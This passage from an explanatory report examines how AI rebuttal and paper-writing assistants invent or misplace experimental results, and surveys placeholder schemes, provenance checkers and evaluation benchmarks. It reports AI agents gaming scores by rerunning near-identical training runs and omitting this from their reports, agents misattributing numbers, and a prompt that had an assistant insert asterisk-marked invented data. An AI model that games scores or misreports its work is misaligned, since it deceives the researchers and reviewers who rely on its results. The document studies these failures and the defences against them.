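An asterisk is a poor way to mark an invented number. Authors often use asterisks in tables to mark statistical significance or footnotes, so a co-author might not realize that the number is invented. Deleting the asterisk also makes the number look like an ordinary result, whereas deleting [TBD] leaves the sentence incomplete.

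The conference version still contains wording from the old system. The rule after the [TBD] rule describes the added experimental data as "speculative (marked with an asterisk)" and requires that, apart from the asterisk, the letter not be easy to recognize as AI-written. An agent following both rules would have to leave out invented data and also mark it with an asterisk. It might reasonably conclude that it should remove a conspicuous [TBD], or that an invented number is acceptable if it has an asterisk. Another rule allows tables of experimental results, which give the agent more cells to fill.

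Ma and colleagues do not measure the effect of the new rule. The main table of scores is identical in the two versions, and neither reports a count of invented values or placeholders in the replies. The scoring rubric may favor the old rule, because a reply can earn five points out of five for evidence by presenting new quantitative results, while one that relies on promises earns two. RebuttalAgent's average for evidence was between 3.2 and 3.4 with the four models tested, so the judge did not rate most replies as full of new results, but we cannot tell from an average how many replies contained an invented result.

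AutoLab released the code in January with the first version of the paper. Its description of the software mentions neither [TBD] nor asterisks. Anyone who installs RebuttalAgent should therefore check which rule the letter-writing prompt contains.

### What a placeholder should record

A bare [TBD] doesn't specify what the author should enter. If a reply contains three of them, the author could easily put LoRA's best run where its average belongs. A better placeholder has a short identifier in the text, such as [TBD LoRA-mean], linked to a fuller description in the plan. The entries below continue the invented example.

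| Field | Entry for comment (c) | Mistake it helps to prevent |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | LoRA-mean | Swapping the values of two gaps |
| Method and settings | LoRA on the same base model, with the best of four learning rates | Using a result from a different setup |
| Dataset | The paper's test set | Entering accuracy on the data used for tuning |
| Metric and unit | Accuracy in percent, to one decimal place | Entering an error rate, or 0.82 for 82% |
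| Runs and statistic | Average of five seeds | Presenting the best run as the average |

The author should settle these fields before seeing any results. Otherwise it is tempting to look at the five LoRA runs and then decide whether to report the average, the median or the weakest.

The identifier also matters because the same result can appear in several places. LoRA's average might be in the reply to one reviewer, a summary for all reviewers and a table in the revised paper. If all three use LoRA-mean, the author enters the value once, and a later correction changes every copy.

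### Rewriting the reply to comment (c)

Suppose the assistant's first draft has a table with 84.1% for the authors' method and an invented 81.7% for LoRA, followed by the sentence "Our method outperforms LoRA by 2.4 points."

Replacing the invented accuracy with a bare placeholder gives "LoRA reaches [TBD], which confirms the advantage of our method." This sentence has the same fault as the ImageNet example. An author in a hurry might fill in 85.3% and send a sentence that contradicts itself.

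A neutral draft describes the measurement and leaves the verdict until later:

"We trained LoRA on the same data with the same five seeds. Its average test accuracy was [TBD LoRA-mean]%, with runs from [TBD LoRA-low]% to [TBD LoRA-high]%. Our method averaged 84.1%, with runs from 83.2% to 84.9%."

Even this version is false until the training has finished, because it begins "We trained LoRA." The past tense is convenient in a draft the author will complete, but the placeholders must prevent the whole passage from being sent, not just the sentence with the missing numbers.

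The reply also needs an ending, and the authors should decide in advance what counts as a win, a tie or a loss. Suppose their own five accuracies are 83.2%, 83.9%, 84.1%, 84.4% and 84.9%. The standard deviation, a measure of the typical distance from the average, is about 0.63 points. A 95% confidence interval for the difference between the two methods is roughly

d ± 2.3 × √(s₁²/5 + s₂²/5),

where d is the authors' average minus LoRA's, and s₁ and s₂ are the two standard deviations. The factor 2.3 suits five runs of each method with similar variation. If LoRA varies as much as the authors' method, the margin is about 0.9 points either way. LoRA would have to average about 83.1% or less for a clear win, and about 85.1% or more for a clear loss.

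| Result | Ending |
|---|---|
| Win: the whole interval is above zero | "On this test set, our method is more accurate by [TBD gap-size] points." |
| Tie: the interval includes zero | "These runs do not show a clear difference in accuracy between the methods." |
| Loss: the whole interval is below zero | "On this test set, LoRA is more accurate by [TBD gap-size] points." |

"Tie" here means that the runs did not settle which method is better. It doesn't mean that the methods are equally good, and more runs might separate them. The interval covers only the variation between seeds, so it can't show whether the same method would do better on other data.

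Once the author has entered the results, a program can use them to choose the ending. This is safer than asking the assistant to write one at that point, because the assistant could describe a gap of 0.4 points as "a consistent improvement." None of the endings explains why one method did better, because the planned experiment doesn't test any explanation.

If the runs fail or finish too late, the authors need a replacement for the whole passage, such as "We have not completed a comparison with LoRA and make no claim to be more accurate." They should approve it while they still have time to think about it.

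### Tables, figures and error bars

Authors commonly put the best result in a table in bold, so a table with 84.1% in bold and [TBD] for LoRA has the same fault as the ImageNet sentence, because it implies that 84.1% is better than a result that does not exist yet. Authors should leave out bold type, rankings and columns of differences until they have every result these depend on.

An average that depends on a missing result should remain a placeholder too. Suppose the revised paper compares the methods on three datasets and LoRA's result is missing for the hardest one. Averaging the two available results would make LoRA look better than it should, while a spreadsheet that treats the empty cell as zero would make it look much worse. A dash is a bad choice for the missing result because readers may take it to mean that the experiment doesn't apply.

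Figures are riskier because code that draws a chart needs numbers to draw. An assistant might supply dummy values to check the layout, and the finished image would not show where they came from. FabScore found simulated and fixed values in the code behind AI-written papers, which suggests that this danger is real. The plotting code should read the results file and, if the file is missing, produce an empty frame with the words "LoRA runs not complete." Before the run, the caption should describe the axes, as in "Accuracy of each method over five seeds," and leave out any trend, such as "Our method is more stable than LoRA."

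An error bar is a line on a chart that shows how uncertain or variable a result is, and the "±" in a table does the same. The five invented accuracies could give 84.1 ± 0.6 if the authors report the standard deviation, or 84.1 ± 0.3 if they report the standard error, which estimates the uncertainty of the average. Both are correct, but a table that used one for LoRA and the other for the authors' method would be misleading, so the placeholder must name the quantity after the "±" as well as the number of runs. If the team manages only one LoRA run, it has no variation to report, and the author should remove the placeholder for the "±" value rather than fill it.

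Conclusions that depend on a missing value often appear far from its placeholder. The summary for all reviewers might begin "New experiments confirm that our method improves on existing techniques", several paragraphs away from [TBD LoRA-mean]. The system should link every such sentence to the same identifier and hold it back along with the number. These sentences are hard for a program to find because "confirm", "remains competitive" and "as expected" can all imply a result. The author can search the draft for each mention of LoRA, suppose that LoRA performed better than the new method, and hold back any sentence that would then be false.

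### A later rewrite that fills the gap

A well-made placeholder can disappear when another agent edits the prose. AutoLab's list of agents includes, after the letter writer, a "Rebuttal Reviewer" that polishes the final letter. Ma and colleagues do not print its instructions, so readers can't tell whether it must preserve [TBD].

Automated refinement reduced factual support in Ruan and Gurevych's experiments. An agent revising a letter to make it more specific and persuasive may replace a placeholder such as "[TBD LoRA-mean]" with an invented result such as "81.7%", because a number serves both aims better.

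A program can catch that change by comparing the text before and after polishing to check that every placeholder is still there and no new number has appeared. Replacing LoRA-mean with 81.7% would fail both checks. Adding "which confirms the strength of our approach" would pass both, so it is better to lock any passage that contains a placeholder and let the polishing agent work on the rest. The author should still compare the two versions, since the agent could add a claim about LoRA elsewhere.

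### Placeholders and example values left in the final text

Authors do send out text that they haven't checked. *From "Arbitrary Timberland" To "Skyline Charts"* (2025) reports that published papers contained phrases such as "regenerate response", the label of a button in ChatGPT, and "as of my last knowledge update in". These phrases show that obvious chatbot remnants can survive to publication, though they are not placeholders for results. The reply in *Dancing in Chains* that cited "Section X.Y" did contain an unfilled placeholder, but for a section number rather than a result.

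The research repository arXiv now penalizes such remnants. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, announced the penalty on X in May 2026, in a post that FlowingData (2026) and 404 Media quoted. If a paper contains incontrovertible evidence that its authors did not check a language model's output, they face a one-year ban. One of Dietterich's examples of such evidence is a note stating that "the data in this table is illustrative" and asking the author to fill in the real numbers. He does not name a paper that contained this note, so the example does not show how often such notes appear.

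In CERN Courier (2026), arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, also says that arXiv can suspend authors whose paper still contains an instruction to fill in real numbers. The repository looks for suspect papers with a detection algorithm and accepts complaints from readers. It typically holds all co-authors responsible, including those who never saw the assistant's draft. The rule covers papers on arXiv, not replies on a conference website, but it would apply if the authors posted a revised paper to arXiv with an unfinished LoRA table.

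Dietterich's example is riskier than a [TBD] because the table already contains numbers. If the author deletes the note but forgets the table, the illustrative values become fabricated results, and the best evidence against them is gone. The asterisks in RebuttalAgent's January prompt carry the same risk. A leftover [TBD] is embarrassing, but the reviewer can at least see that the result is missing. An assistant should therefore never fill out a draft with realistic numbers, even labeled ones.

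The system should not produce a final letter while any placeholder remains. It should search the letter, including the text inside figures, for "[TBD" and common substitutes such as "XX.X" and "??". A search alone would pass a letter in which someone had deleted the placeholder and left "LoRA reaches a lower accuracy." The system therefore also needs a list of all the identifiers it has issued and, for each one, either a value from the author or the author's decision to withdraw the passage.

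No such check can stop an author from copying an unfinished draft from the screen into a conference's web form. Every draft should therefore carry a prominent warning that it is incomplete, and the clean version should become available only after the check. If time runs out before the LoRA result is ready, the system can offer the approved statement that the comparison is unfinished, so that the answers to comments (a) and (b) can still be submitted on time.

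### Similar rules in other writing tools

ResearAI's *Rebuttal* is a file of instructions for DeepScientist, an AI research agent. It forbids inventing experimental results or describing changes to the paper that nobody has made. Where a detail is unknown, the agent should write AUTHOR TO FILL. This shows more clearly than [TBD] who has to act, but it doesn't record the metric, the dataset or the number of runs.

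In the plan that goes with the letter, each reviewer comment gets a permanent identifier such as R1-C1, and each additional experiment must refer to at least one of them. Before an experiment, the agent writes down the required metrics, a hypothesis, a minimal criterion for success and fallback wording in case the work can't be finished in time. For comment (c), the criterion could be the rule for choosing between the three endings. The hypothesis must stay out of the letter, where "we expect to outperform LoRA" could easily become "we outperform LoRA". ResearAI's instructions require the authors to narrow a claim if new evidence no longer supports it.

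ResearAI also tells the agent not to finalize the reply while important, feasible experiments remain unresolved, unless a note explains what is blocking them. This is weaker than a check by a separate program because it depends on the agent obeying the instruction. The file also doesn't require the author to approve the note.

ARIS's *rebuttal skill*, a similar set of instructions, has the agent pause by default when a reviewer's concern calls for new evidence and show the user what is missing. The user can change a setting to let the agent run additional experiments automatically instead. ARIS also puts the drafted replies through at least one round of outside criticism, and up to five for the most important replies. These rounds may improve the arguments, but in each one a critic could call a placeholder unconvincing and the agent could then remove it.

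Neither ResearAI nor ARIS reports a test of these rules. In the closest evidence, Ruan and Gurevych found that one of their five models never used the placeholders it was allowed to leave when given only the review. Their figures do not show how often the sentence around a placeholder assumed a result, as the sentence in RebuttalAgent's ImageNet example does.

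## Filling the placeholders and tracing each number to its run

When the LoRA runs finish, the assistant has real results for comment (c), but it can still report the wrong ones. A finished experiment leaves behind many similar numbers from tuning, single seeds and abandoned attempts, but the reply needs only an average and a range.

Suppose the authors' results file contains the nine runs below, which are invented like the rest of the example. The authors first compared four learning rates on data set aside for tuning. They then trained LoRA five times with the best rate and measured its accuracy on the test set.

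| Run | Learning rate | Seed | Data | LoRA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tune-1 | 0.00003 | 0 | Tuning | 80.8% |
| tune-2 | 0.0001 | 0 | Tuning | 82.1% |
| tune-3 | 0.0003 | 0 | Tuning | 82.9% |
| tune-4 | 0.001 | 0 | Tuning | 81.5% |
| final-1 | 0.0003 | 1 | Test | 83.3% |
| final-2 | 0.0003 | 2 | Test | 82.9% |
| final-3 | 0.0003 | 3 | Test | 84.0% |
| final-4 | 0.0003 | 4 | Test | 83.1% |
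| final-5 | 0.0003 | 5 | Test | 83.7% |

The value 82.9% appears under both tune-3 and final-2. An assistant filling in [TBD LoRA-mean] might take it from tune-3, the best tuning run, and write "LoRA's average test accuracy was 82.9%." The paper's method would then lead by 1.2 points, enough for the program that chooses the ending to select a win. But the five final runs average 83.4%, so the lead is only 0.7 points. That is within the margin of error of about 0.8 points, so the correct ending is a tie.

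A co-author who searched the file for 82.9 would probably miss the mistake, because the value is there and one of the two runs used the test set.

### Real numbers in the wrong place

Alfaqeeh and colleagues measured how often AI research agents make this kind of mistake. They took 18 submissions from *Into the Unknown*, the benchmark of follow-up studies, and labeled 256 numbers by hand. For each number, the annotators saw the surrounding text and the three closest matches in the agent's result files, and could look through the other files.

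| Label | Numbers |
|---|---|
| The files contain this value for the result described | 158 |
| The files contain this value only for something else | 47 |
| The value is not in the files | 6 |
| Not a reported result, for example a setting | 45 |

Of the 53 numbers without proper support, 47 were real values in the wrong place. The sample contained more easily traceable numbers than a typical paper does. After correcting for this, Alfaqeeh and colleagues put the share of misattributed values at 81%.

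Some agents had reported a baseline's result as the proposed method's, or a standard deviation as an average error. One gave a single seed's result as the average of three, much like the mistake with LoRA. Another paper reported a figure of 1.57 for extra computing operations, but the only match in the logs was a step that had taken 1.57 seconds.

Some of the missing numbers came from earlier papers, and others looked like calculations that the agent had made while writing and never saved, so the six were not necessarily invented.

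Both annotators belonged to the research team. When one relabeled 20 numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all toward misattribution, so the count of 47 may be slightly low. But the four-in-five share comes from agents that had run experiments and had many real numbers to confuse, so it is weak evidence about a rebuttal assistant that has no LoRA results.

### Checking the source as well as the value

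A check that only searched the result files for each value accepted 87% of the unsupported numbers in one sample and 95% in the other. Large experiments produce so many numbers that almost any value turns up somewhere. When Alfaqeeh and colleagues altered the last digits of 1,351 reported numbers, 88% of the false values still matched something in the files.

Their own checker also compares the words around the number with the words around each match. It uses no language model and works in five steps:

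1. It collects every number in the paper that has a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, together with the nearby text. For a table, this means the row label, column heading and caption.
2. It lists the values in files that programs wrote, such as logs and results tables, with their headings and file names. It leaves out the paper, the code and the agent's notes, because a number there is no evidence that an experiment produced it.
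3. It keeps the values that round to the reported number and discards those from long lists of raw data.
4. It scores how well the words match. If C is the set of words around the reported number and E the set around a value in the files, the score is |C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|). The best match must score at least 0.12.
5. It repeats the scoring with up to ten decoys, which are false values 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units above or below the reported number in its last decimal place. No decoy may score as high as the reported number.

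The checker certifies a number if it passes the last two steps. It labels the number "unattributed" if a match exists but fails either step, and "untraced" if no match exists.

A simplified calculation for "LoRA's average test accuracy was 82.9%" shows why the decoys matter. The main words are "LoRA," "average," "test" and "accuracy." If the words attached to final-2 are "LoRA," "final," "test" and "accuracy," the two sets share three words out of five, and the score is 3 / (√5 × √4), or 0.67, well above the threshold. But the decoys 83.1, 83.3 and 83.7 match three other final runs with the same words, so they also score 0.67 and the checker does not certify the number.

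The checker would not certify the correct average of 83.4% either, because it is not in the file. The authors can fix this by having the experiment script save the average under the name "LoRA average test accuracy." The score for 83.4 would then be 1, above the best decoy's 0.67. If they named it "LoRA mean test accuracy" instead, the synonym would lower the score to 0.67, tying it with the decoy 84.0, and the checker would not certify the correct number.

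### What "not verified" means

When the checker certifies a number, it is usually right. Of the 85 labeled numbers it certified, the annotators had traced 78 (92%) to the right result. On papers set aside for the final test, it was right on 27 of 29. The word score accounted for most of the rejections of misattributed numbers. The decoys helped little with those, but they reduced the share of deliberately false values that passed from 18.9% to 1.3%.

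However, the checker certifies only about 23% of the results in a typical paper. Of the 126 labeled results it did not certify, the annotators had traced 80 to the right source, so treating "not verified" as "false" would have been wrong for most of them.

A correct number can still fail the tracing check. A sentence that reports several results contains words about all of them, which lowers the score for each. In a large grid of similar experiments, the decoys often match neighboring results equally well. An agent may also calculate an average while writing and never save it. Only 14% of the numbers in the Claude Opus 5.5 papers passed, although 99% of the values occurred somewhere in the model's files. Alfaqeeh and colleagues read 14 of the numbers that failed. Some were traceable but appeared in crowded sentences, and the agent had apparently calculated others as it wrote.

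A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, given the same evidence as the annotators, recognized 95% of the traceable numbers, more than the checker did, but it also accepted 19 of the 47 misattributed numbers. The checker accepted only seven of all 53 unsupported numbers. Of the 129 numbers not used to tune the methods, the checker and the model both accepted 52, and 51 of those were traceable. Alfaqeeh and colleagues recommend letting the checker certify the numbers it can, using a language model to sort the rest, and leaving the final decision on those to a person.

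A reply to comment (c) has only a few numbers, so an author can easily check them all by opening the results file for each one. An automatic check is more useful for a revised paper with several new tables.

### Letting a program copy the numbers

Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest inserting values directly from result files instead of retyping them. They expect this to remove most of the misattribution they found, though they did not test it. For the LoRA comparison, a short script could read the results file, calculate the averages and write the table. If the authors later found a bug and repeated a run, the script would update every number that depended on that run.

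*Autonomous LLM-driven research from data to human-verifiable research papers* (Ifargan, Hafner and colleagues, 2024; published in *NEJM AI* in 2025) describes data-to-paper, a system that applies this idea to whole papers. The system has language models write and run the analysis of a dataset, and it records which lines of code produced each output file.

Before a model writes the results section, the program gives every available number its own label. The model must attach the matching label to each number it uses, and the program checks that the number and label agree. For a new value, such as the difference between two results, the model writes a formula and an explanation, and the program does the arithmetic. Readers can click on a number in the finished paper and trace it back through the formula, the table and the output file to the code.

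When a value is missing, data-to-paper tells the model to write "[unknown]," and the program then abandons the run. This is stricter than using [TBD], but it makes sense for a system that can produce another paper in about an hour.

The links show where a number came from, but not whether it belongs in the sentence. A model could correctly label 82.9 as coming from tune-3 and still describe it as an average on the test set. The reader would have to follow the link to see the mistake.

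Links also don't prevent a faulty analysis. Ifargan and colleagues found major errors in two of the first ten papers their system wrote, and in 10–20% of the papers it wrote when they later asked it to reproduce simple published studies. In one of the first two, the analysis was correct but the system misinterpreted it. These rates come from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and from papers written before the system had links, so they don't measure how much linking helps.

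### Recipes for numbers

A newer approach lets the agent write freely but requires it to explain how to recalculate each number. In *PaperAnchor* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026), this explanation is called a recipe, and consists of a few lines of Python that calculate the value from the raw data and a one-line description of what they compute. Whenever the agent edits the paper, a program runs the recipe and compares the result with the printed number.

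The recipe must read at least one data file, and it can't simply contain the answer. It may use only files that existed when the writing session began and have not changed since, so the agent can't create a results file and then cite it. Authors waiting for LoRA runs would have to start a new session once those finish. They would also have to write the reply in LaTeX, because the automatic check covers only LaTeX files.

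To test the check, Nguyen and Bagci planted 138 errors in 24 papers, up to six in each, and asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to revise the papers.

| How the check worked | Average errors left per paper |
|---|---|
| No check | 3.08 |
| The agent could run it if it chose | 2.96 |
| It ran after every edit and reported errors | 0 |
| It blocked edits that contained errors | 0 |
| The program filled in each number from its recipe | 0 |

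The optional check helped very little. The automatic check worked even when the agent had instructions to keep the paper's main results favorable. But the planted errors were all in numbers that already had correct recipes, which is the easiest case for this kind of check.

Agents' own mistakes are a harder test of the recipe check. In a sample of numbers that agents had added while revising papers, two people found 16 errors by recalculating the results. The recipe check had flagged 14 of them, along with 27 correct numbers. In the two it missed, the recipe calculated something slightly different from what the sentence described. For example, one recipe counted 14 data series, but two were variants of others, so the correct count was 12. A recipe that read tune-3 and labeled it "LoRA accuracy at the best learning rate" would pass in the same way.

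### What ScientistCrew adds

*ScientistCrew* (Nguyen and Bagci, 2026) uses the same check in a larger system of 30 agents that turns a finished study into a paper. One agent writes the recipes, and the program builds every table from their values, so no agent types a number into a table. Another agent records each claim that the paper may make, with its evidence and scope. A third adds a statistical test for each comparison, and the program rejects any claim of a significant difference that the test does not support. In the LoRA example, a test like this would stop a writer from presenting a gap of 0.7 points as a win.

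Two people checked 618 numbers in five finished papers, two by ScientistCrew and three by a single agent. They found only one wrong number, in a single-agent paper. More often, a paper claimed more than its experiment showed. One paper stated that noisy labels reduce the accuracy of "linear classifiers" when the study had tested only one, logistic regression.

Wrong numbers were much rarer here than in the labeled sample from *Into the Unknown*, probably partly because several of the papers described small studies with few results to mix up. Nguyen and Bagci chose their main test study because it was small enough for them to check every claim by hand.

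They then added a list of what each study had not tested. With the list, the agent that reviews claims caught four of the five exaggerated sentences instead of three. They had written the new rules after seeing those sentences, so the gain may be smaller on other papers. A list for the invented paper might contain "methods that train few parameters," with a note that the authors tested only LoRA. The check could then flag a reply that described a tie with LoRA as a tie with all such methods.

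ScientistCrew also includes an agent that revises the paper after a simulated review. If a reviewer's point needs a new experiment, the agent is instructed to narrow the claim and never to invent a result. Nguyen and Bagci do not report how often it follows these instructions. On the two studies that both ScientistCrew and the single agent wrote up, ScientistCrew produced about 90 times as much model output, and its papers had the same average number of errors.

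### Filling in the LoRA results

The placeholder's description prevents the mistake with tune-3. Before the runs began, the authors recorded that LoRA-mean was the average of five seeds on the test set. The recipe should therefore select the test runs with a learning rate of 0.0003, stop if there are not exactly five, and average their accuracies. The other two placeholders use the same five runs.

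| Placeholder | Value | Source | Calculation |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA-mean | 83.4% | final-1 to final-5 | Average |
| LoRA-low | 82.9% | final-2 | Lowest |
| LoRA-high | 84.0% | final-3 | Highest |

This table is the provenance of the three numbers, the record of which runs, file and metric they came from. The value 82.9% does belong in the reply, but only as the lowest of the five test results. The difference from the authors' method is 0.7 points, with a 95% interval from about −0.1 to 1.5, so the program selects the ending for a tie:

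"We trained LoRA on the same data with the same five seeds. We chose the best of four learning rates using separate tuning data. LoRA's average test accuracy was 83.4%, with runs from 82.9% to 84.0%. Our method averaged 84.1%, with runs from 83.2% to 84.9%. These runs do not show a clear difference in accuracy."

An author should still look at the training script, because a recipe can prove that 83.4 follows from the results file, but not that the results came from real training. Simulated values like those FabScore found would pass this check.

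### The best of many runs

A reply can also mislead with numbers that are real and correctly sourced. If the authors ran LoRA five times and their own method 20 times, and reported the best result for each, both numbers would pass a provenance check. But the comparison would favor their own method, because it had more chances of a lucky result.

If accuracies follow a bell curve with the 0.63-point standard deviation of the authors' runs, the best of five runs will be about 0.7 points above the true average, and the best of 20 about 1.2 points above. Either difference matches or exceeds the 0.7-point gap between the two methods.

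AI agents have done something similar. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) reports on InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 hours of GPU time to invent a better way of training a language model after pretraining. When they made little progress, both repeated nearly identical training runs and used chance variation to make their methods look better.

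Both agents' working records show they recognized that the reruns would inflate their scores. Fable 5 wrote that some were "purely to fish for better checkpoints." Its final report mentioned the reruns only briefly and for some of the results, and Sol's did not mention them. Owen and Bye think this was probably reward hacking, which means exploiting the scoring method instead of doing the task. They leave open whether it was intentional cheating or confusion.

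Little of the improvement remained after closer inspection. Without the gains from reruns, Fable 5's method did not improve performance. Sol's method achieved at most 35% of the gain from a recent human-invented method, and only 15% after adjusting for its slower training.

Choosing the best run can be legitimate. In the LoRA example, the learning rate came from four tuning runs, and the model was then retrained with new seeds and measured on different data, so the choice could not inflate the final average by picking out lucky test results. Comparing the four rates on the test set and reporting the best score would have inflated it.

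The reply should therefore state how many runs each number is based on, and how and on which data the authors chose the settings. It should also say which final runs they left out, if any, and why. If final-2 had crashed and the authors had replaced it with a new seed, one sentence would be enough to explain the change. If they had dropped final-3 because 84.0% looked too good for LoRA, the average would have fallen from 83.4% to 83.25%, and no explanation would make the omission acceptable.

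You can't tell from a results file whether someone has deleted runs from it. The program that starts the training should therefore keep its own list of every run, including failures. The form for filling in the placeholder should show the author how many runs are on that list and how many are included in the average, and the author should explain any difference in the reply.

The same applies to the authors' own method. If they tried 40 settings for it and four for LoRA, a reviewer needs both numbers to judge whether the comparison was fair.

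## Testing whether an assistant invents results

No published test appears to have measured how much pauses or placeholders reduce invented results in rebuttals. The main test of RebuttalAgent, a staged system designed to use both, used another language model to rate the quality of its replies.

### What RebuttalBench scores

Ma and colleagues built this test, RebuttalBench, from public ICLR 2023 discussions. From about 9,300 review-rebuttal pairs, they chose 20 papers with many reviewers, some of whom were satisfied by the authors' replies and some not. These papers gave 106 cases, which can run over several rounds of discussion.

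An LLM judge, a language model that scores text against a written rubric, gave each reply 0 to 5 points on nine components. Three components cover relevance, three cover the argument and three cover the communication. The overall score is the average of all nine. The judge, Gemini 3 Flash, was also one of the four models tested. Each model wrote replies in one step, and then again as the model inside RebuttalAgent.

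| Model | Direct generation | RebuttalAgent | Overall gain | Gain in evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 3.57 | 4.08 | 0.51 | 0.22 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 3.82 | 4.25 | 0.43 | 0.10 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.85 | 4.23 | 0.38 | 0.09 |
| GPT-5 mini | 3.48 | 4.05 | 0.57 | 0.39 |

Averaging the published component scores gives slightly smaller gains of 0.33 to 0.55. Specificity improved most for every model, by 0.72 to 1.33 points. GPT-5 mini also gave RebuttalAgent's replies higher scores when it judged the Gemini versions, 4.13 to 3.84, so the improvement does not depend on Gemini judging its own work.

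Ma and colleagues then tested the system on Gemini with one part removed at a time. Removing outside papers lowered specificity by 0.30, constructiveness by 0.27 and coverage by 0.25. Removing the step that splits reviews into single concerns lowered scores by at most 0.17. Removing the checkers changed no score by more than 0.06, and coverage rose from 4.51 to 4.54.

They attribute that rise to the extra padding in unchecked replies. In their example, a reviewer asked how "utility" differed from "reward", and the unchecked reply added definitions of other terms, including "Social Graph", that had little to do with the question. They call these additions hallucinated and say that such padding inflates the coverage score the judge gives.

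Ma and colleagues did not test the system without its pause or its [TBD] rule. In the main runs, nobody was at the checkpoint, so no author could carry out an action item before the system wrote the letter. The system could therefore answer a critique like comment (c) only with a placeholder, a promise, an argument that avoided the experiment, or an invented result. Ma and colleagues do not report how often each of these occurred.

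### What nine authors could see

The nine researchers who rated replies to 33 comments on their own papers were much better placed to notice invented results, because they knew which experiments they had run. They did not know which system had written each draft. The table compares their 1-to-5 ratings for "faithfulness and argumentation" with the LLM judge's scores for argument quality on the same comments.

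| Model | Authors: direct generation | Authors: RebuttalAgent | Judge: direct generation | Judge: RebuttalAgent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.88 | 4.33 | 3.56 | 3.77 |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.30 | 3.97 | 3.17 | 3.59 |

The authors rated RebuttalAgent's replies about 1.5 points higher than the direct replies, while the judge rated them 0.2 to 0.4 points higher. The scales differ, but we would expect a larger gap in the authors' ratings if they recognized false statements in the direct replies that the judge missed. They may also have found RebuttalAgent's arguments better. We can't separate the two explanations because a single rating covered both faithfulness and argumentation.

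Ma and colleagues write that the authors detected and penalized fabricated results, but give no count. There were only 132 drafts, four for each comment, so Ma and colleagues could have measured the fabrication rate by asking the authors to mark every result they did not recognize.

The authors and the judge tended to rank replies in a similar order, with a Kendall's tau of 0.646. If there were no ties, they ordered about 82% of pairs the same way. This agreement on overall quality doesn't show that the judge can detect invented results, since replies also differ in clarity and in how many of the reviewer's points they cover.

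### Three points for a new result

The judge is a poor detector of invented results because the rubric's scale for evidence gives 5 points for new quantitative results and 2 for promises. "LoRA reaches 81.7%" fits the description of a 5 whether or not anyone trained LoRA, while "We will run this comparison" fits the description of a 2.

Evidence is one of nine equally weighted components, so the difference of 3 points changes the overall score by 3/9, or 0.33. That is nearly as much as the 0.38 points Gemini gained from using the full RebuttalAgent. An invented number could raise other component scores too, because the top score for coverage requires specific details such as numbers and examples. The judge's instructions warn against vague language, circular reasoning and unfulfilled promises, but not against invented results.

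RebuttalAgent's evidence scores rose by 0.09 to 0.39, which added only 0.01 to 0.04 to the overall averages. Most of the improvement came from elsewhere, so the results don't show that RebuttalAgent scored well by inventing results. But the scores would look much the same whether both systems invented results equally often or neither did.

Ma and colleagues also do not report how the judge scored [TBD]. It might score "LoRA reaches [TBD]%" as a promise, worth 2 points, or give it more because of the surrounding table. The judge may never have scored a reply containing [TBD], because the published scores are the same as in the January version of the paper, which used a prompt that still required invented values.

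In a separate example, they praise RebuttalAgent for "new quantitative arguments", such as calculating mutual information (a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another) to prove that a method filters out noise. They do not say who did the calculation, or whether anyone did. A grader without access to the experiments can reward invented results. Miyai and colleagues saw this happen when made-up ablations raised their system's review score.

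### Telling the judge to look for fabrication

One possible remedy is to tell the judge to watch for invented results. *BadScientist* tested this on papers that had no real experiments behind them. Three OpenAI models from 2025 (o3, o4-mini and GPT-4.1) reviewed the papers, and the researchers used 200 ICLR 2025 submissions to set the average score needed for acceptance.

With a threshold chosen to match the conference's acceptance rate of about 32%, the reviewers accepted 32% to 67% of the fabricated papers, depending on how the papers presented their claims. With a more lenient threshold, at which human reviewers would probably accept at least half of the papers, the range was 49% to 82%.

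The reviewers' scores sometimes did not reflect the problems they flagged. At least one of the three raised integrity concerns about 31% to 52% of the papers, but o4-mini gave acceptance-level scores to at least half of the papers it had flagged, and to all of them in some groups.

The researchers then mixed 50 fabricated papers with 50 real ones and told the reviewers to look for fabrication as part of the review. The share of papers with a warning rose from 57% to 86%, but the acceptance rate also rose, from 28% to 44%. The models correctly classified papers as real or fabricated between 45% and 67% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. When o3's only task was detection, it flagged 98% of the fabricated papers and 84% of the real ones.

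Newer models may do better, especially with long papers that contain contradictions. But greater skill is of limited help with a short reply to comment (c), because the reply doesn't show whether a LoRA run exists.

### Checking statements against the author's material

REspEval, the scoring system that Ruan and Gurevych built alongside REspGen, comes closer to a test for fabrication because its judge is given the authors' material. Its factuality score is the share of a reply's statements that this material supports. If the material includes everything the authors know, an invented LoRA accuracy should count as unsupported.

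The material is rarely that complete, and even the real authors' replies scored only 45.8%. A genuine new result that the author had not entered would look the same as an invented one. Adding a full list of the team's runs to the material would remove much of this uncertainty.

An average can also hide the most important fault, an invented result. Suppose one reply contains 20 statements, of which 19 are supported and one is an invented LoRA accuracy. Its factuality score is 95%. An honest reply with ten statements, three of them about plans that the material doesn't mention, would score 70%.

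REspEval's separate quality scores share the weakness of RebuttalBench. GPT-5 assigns them, and the top score for specificity goes to replies rich in details such as numbers, metrics and ablations. The scores fell when Ruan and Gurevych made replies vaguer or paired them with the wrong review. The average score for addressing the reviewer's point dropped by 1.46 points out of 5 for the vaguer replies and by 2.50 for the mismatched ones. But they did not test whether adding an invented result to an honest reply raised its score. Twelve experienced researchers mostly agreed with GPT-5's scores, but they could consult only passages from the papers, not the experiment records.

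Khatri and Patwardhan let their judge consult the real authors' rebuttals, but they still caution that a language model may be a biased judge and miss scientific nuances.

### The nearest benchmarks of 2026

*PhantomFill* (Usman, 2026) tested what 13 models do when the material they are given does not contain the answer, though not in rebuttals. In one kind of item, the models had to describe people's reactions to a social media post that showed how many replies it had received but not their text.

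How often GPT-5.5 invented a reaction depended on the answer format. It did so once in 40 attempts when it could answer in ordinary prose, never when it filled in a form that allowed "insufficient evidence", and all 40 times when the form had required fields and no such option. A results table with an empty row for LoRA might similarly lead a rebuttal assistant to invent results, although the assistant could write "not run" in the cells.

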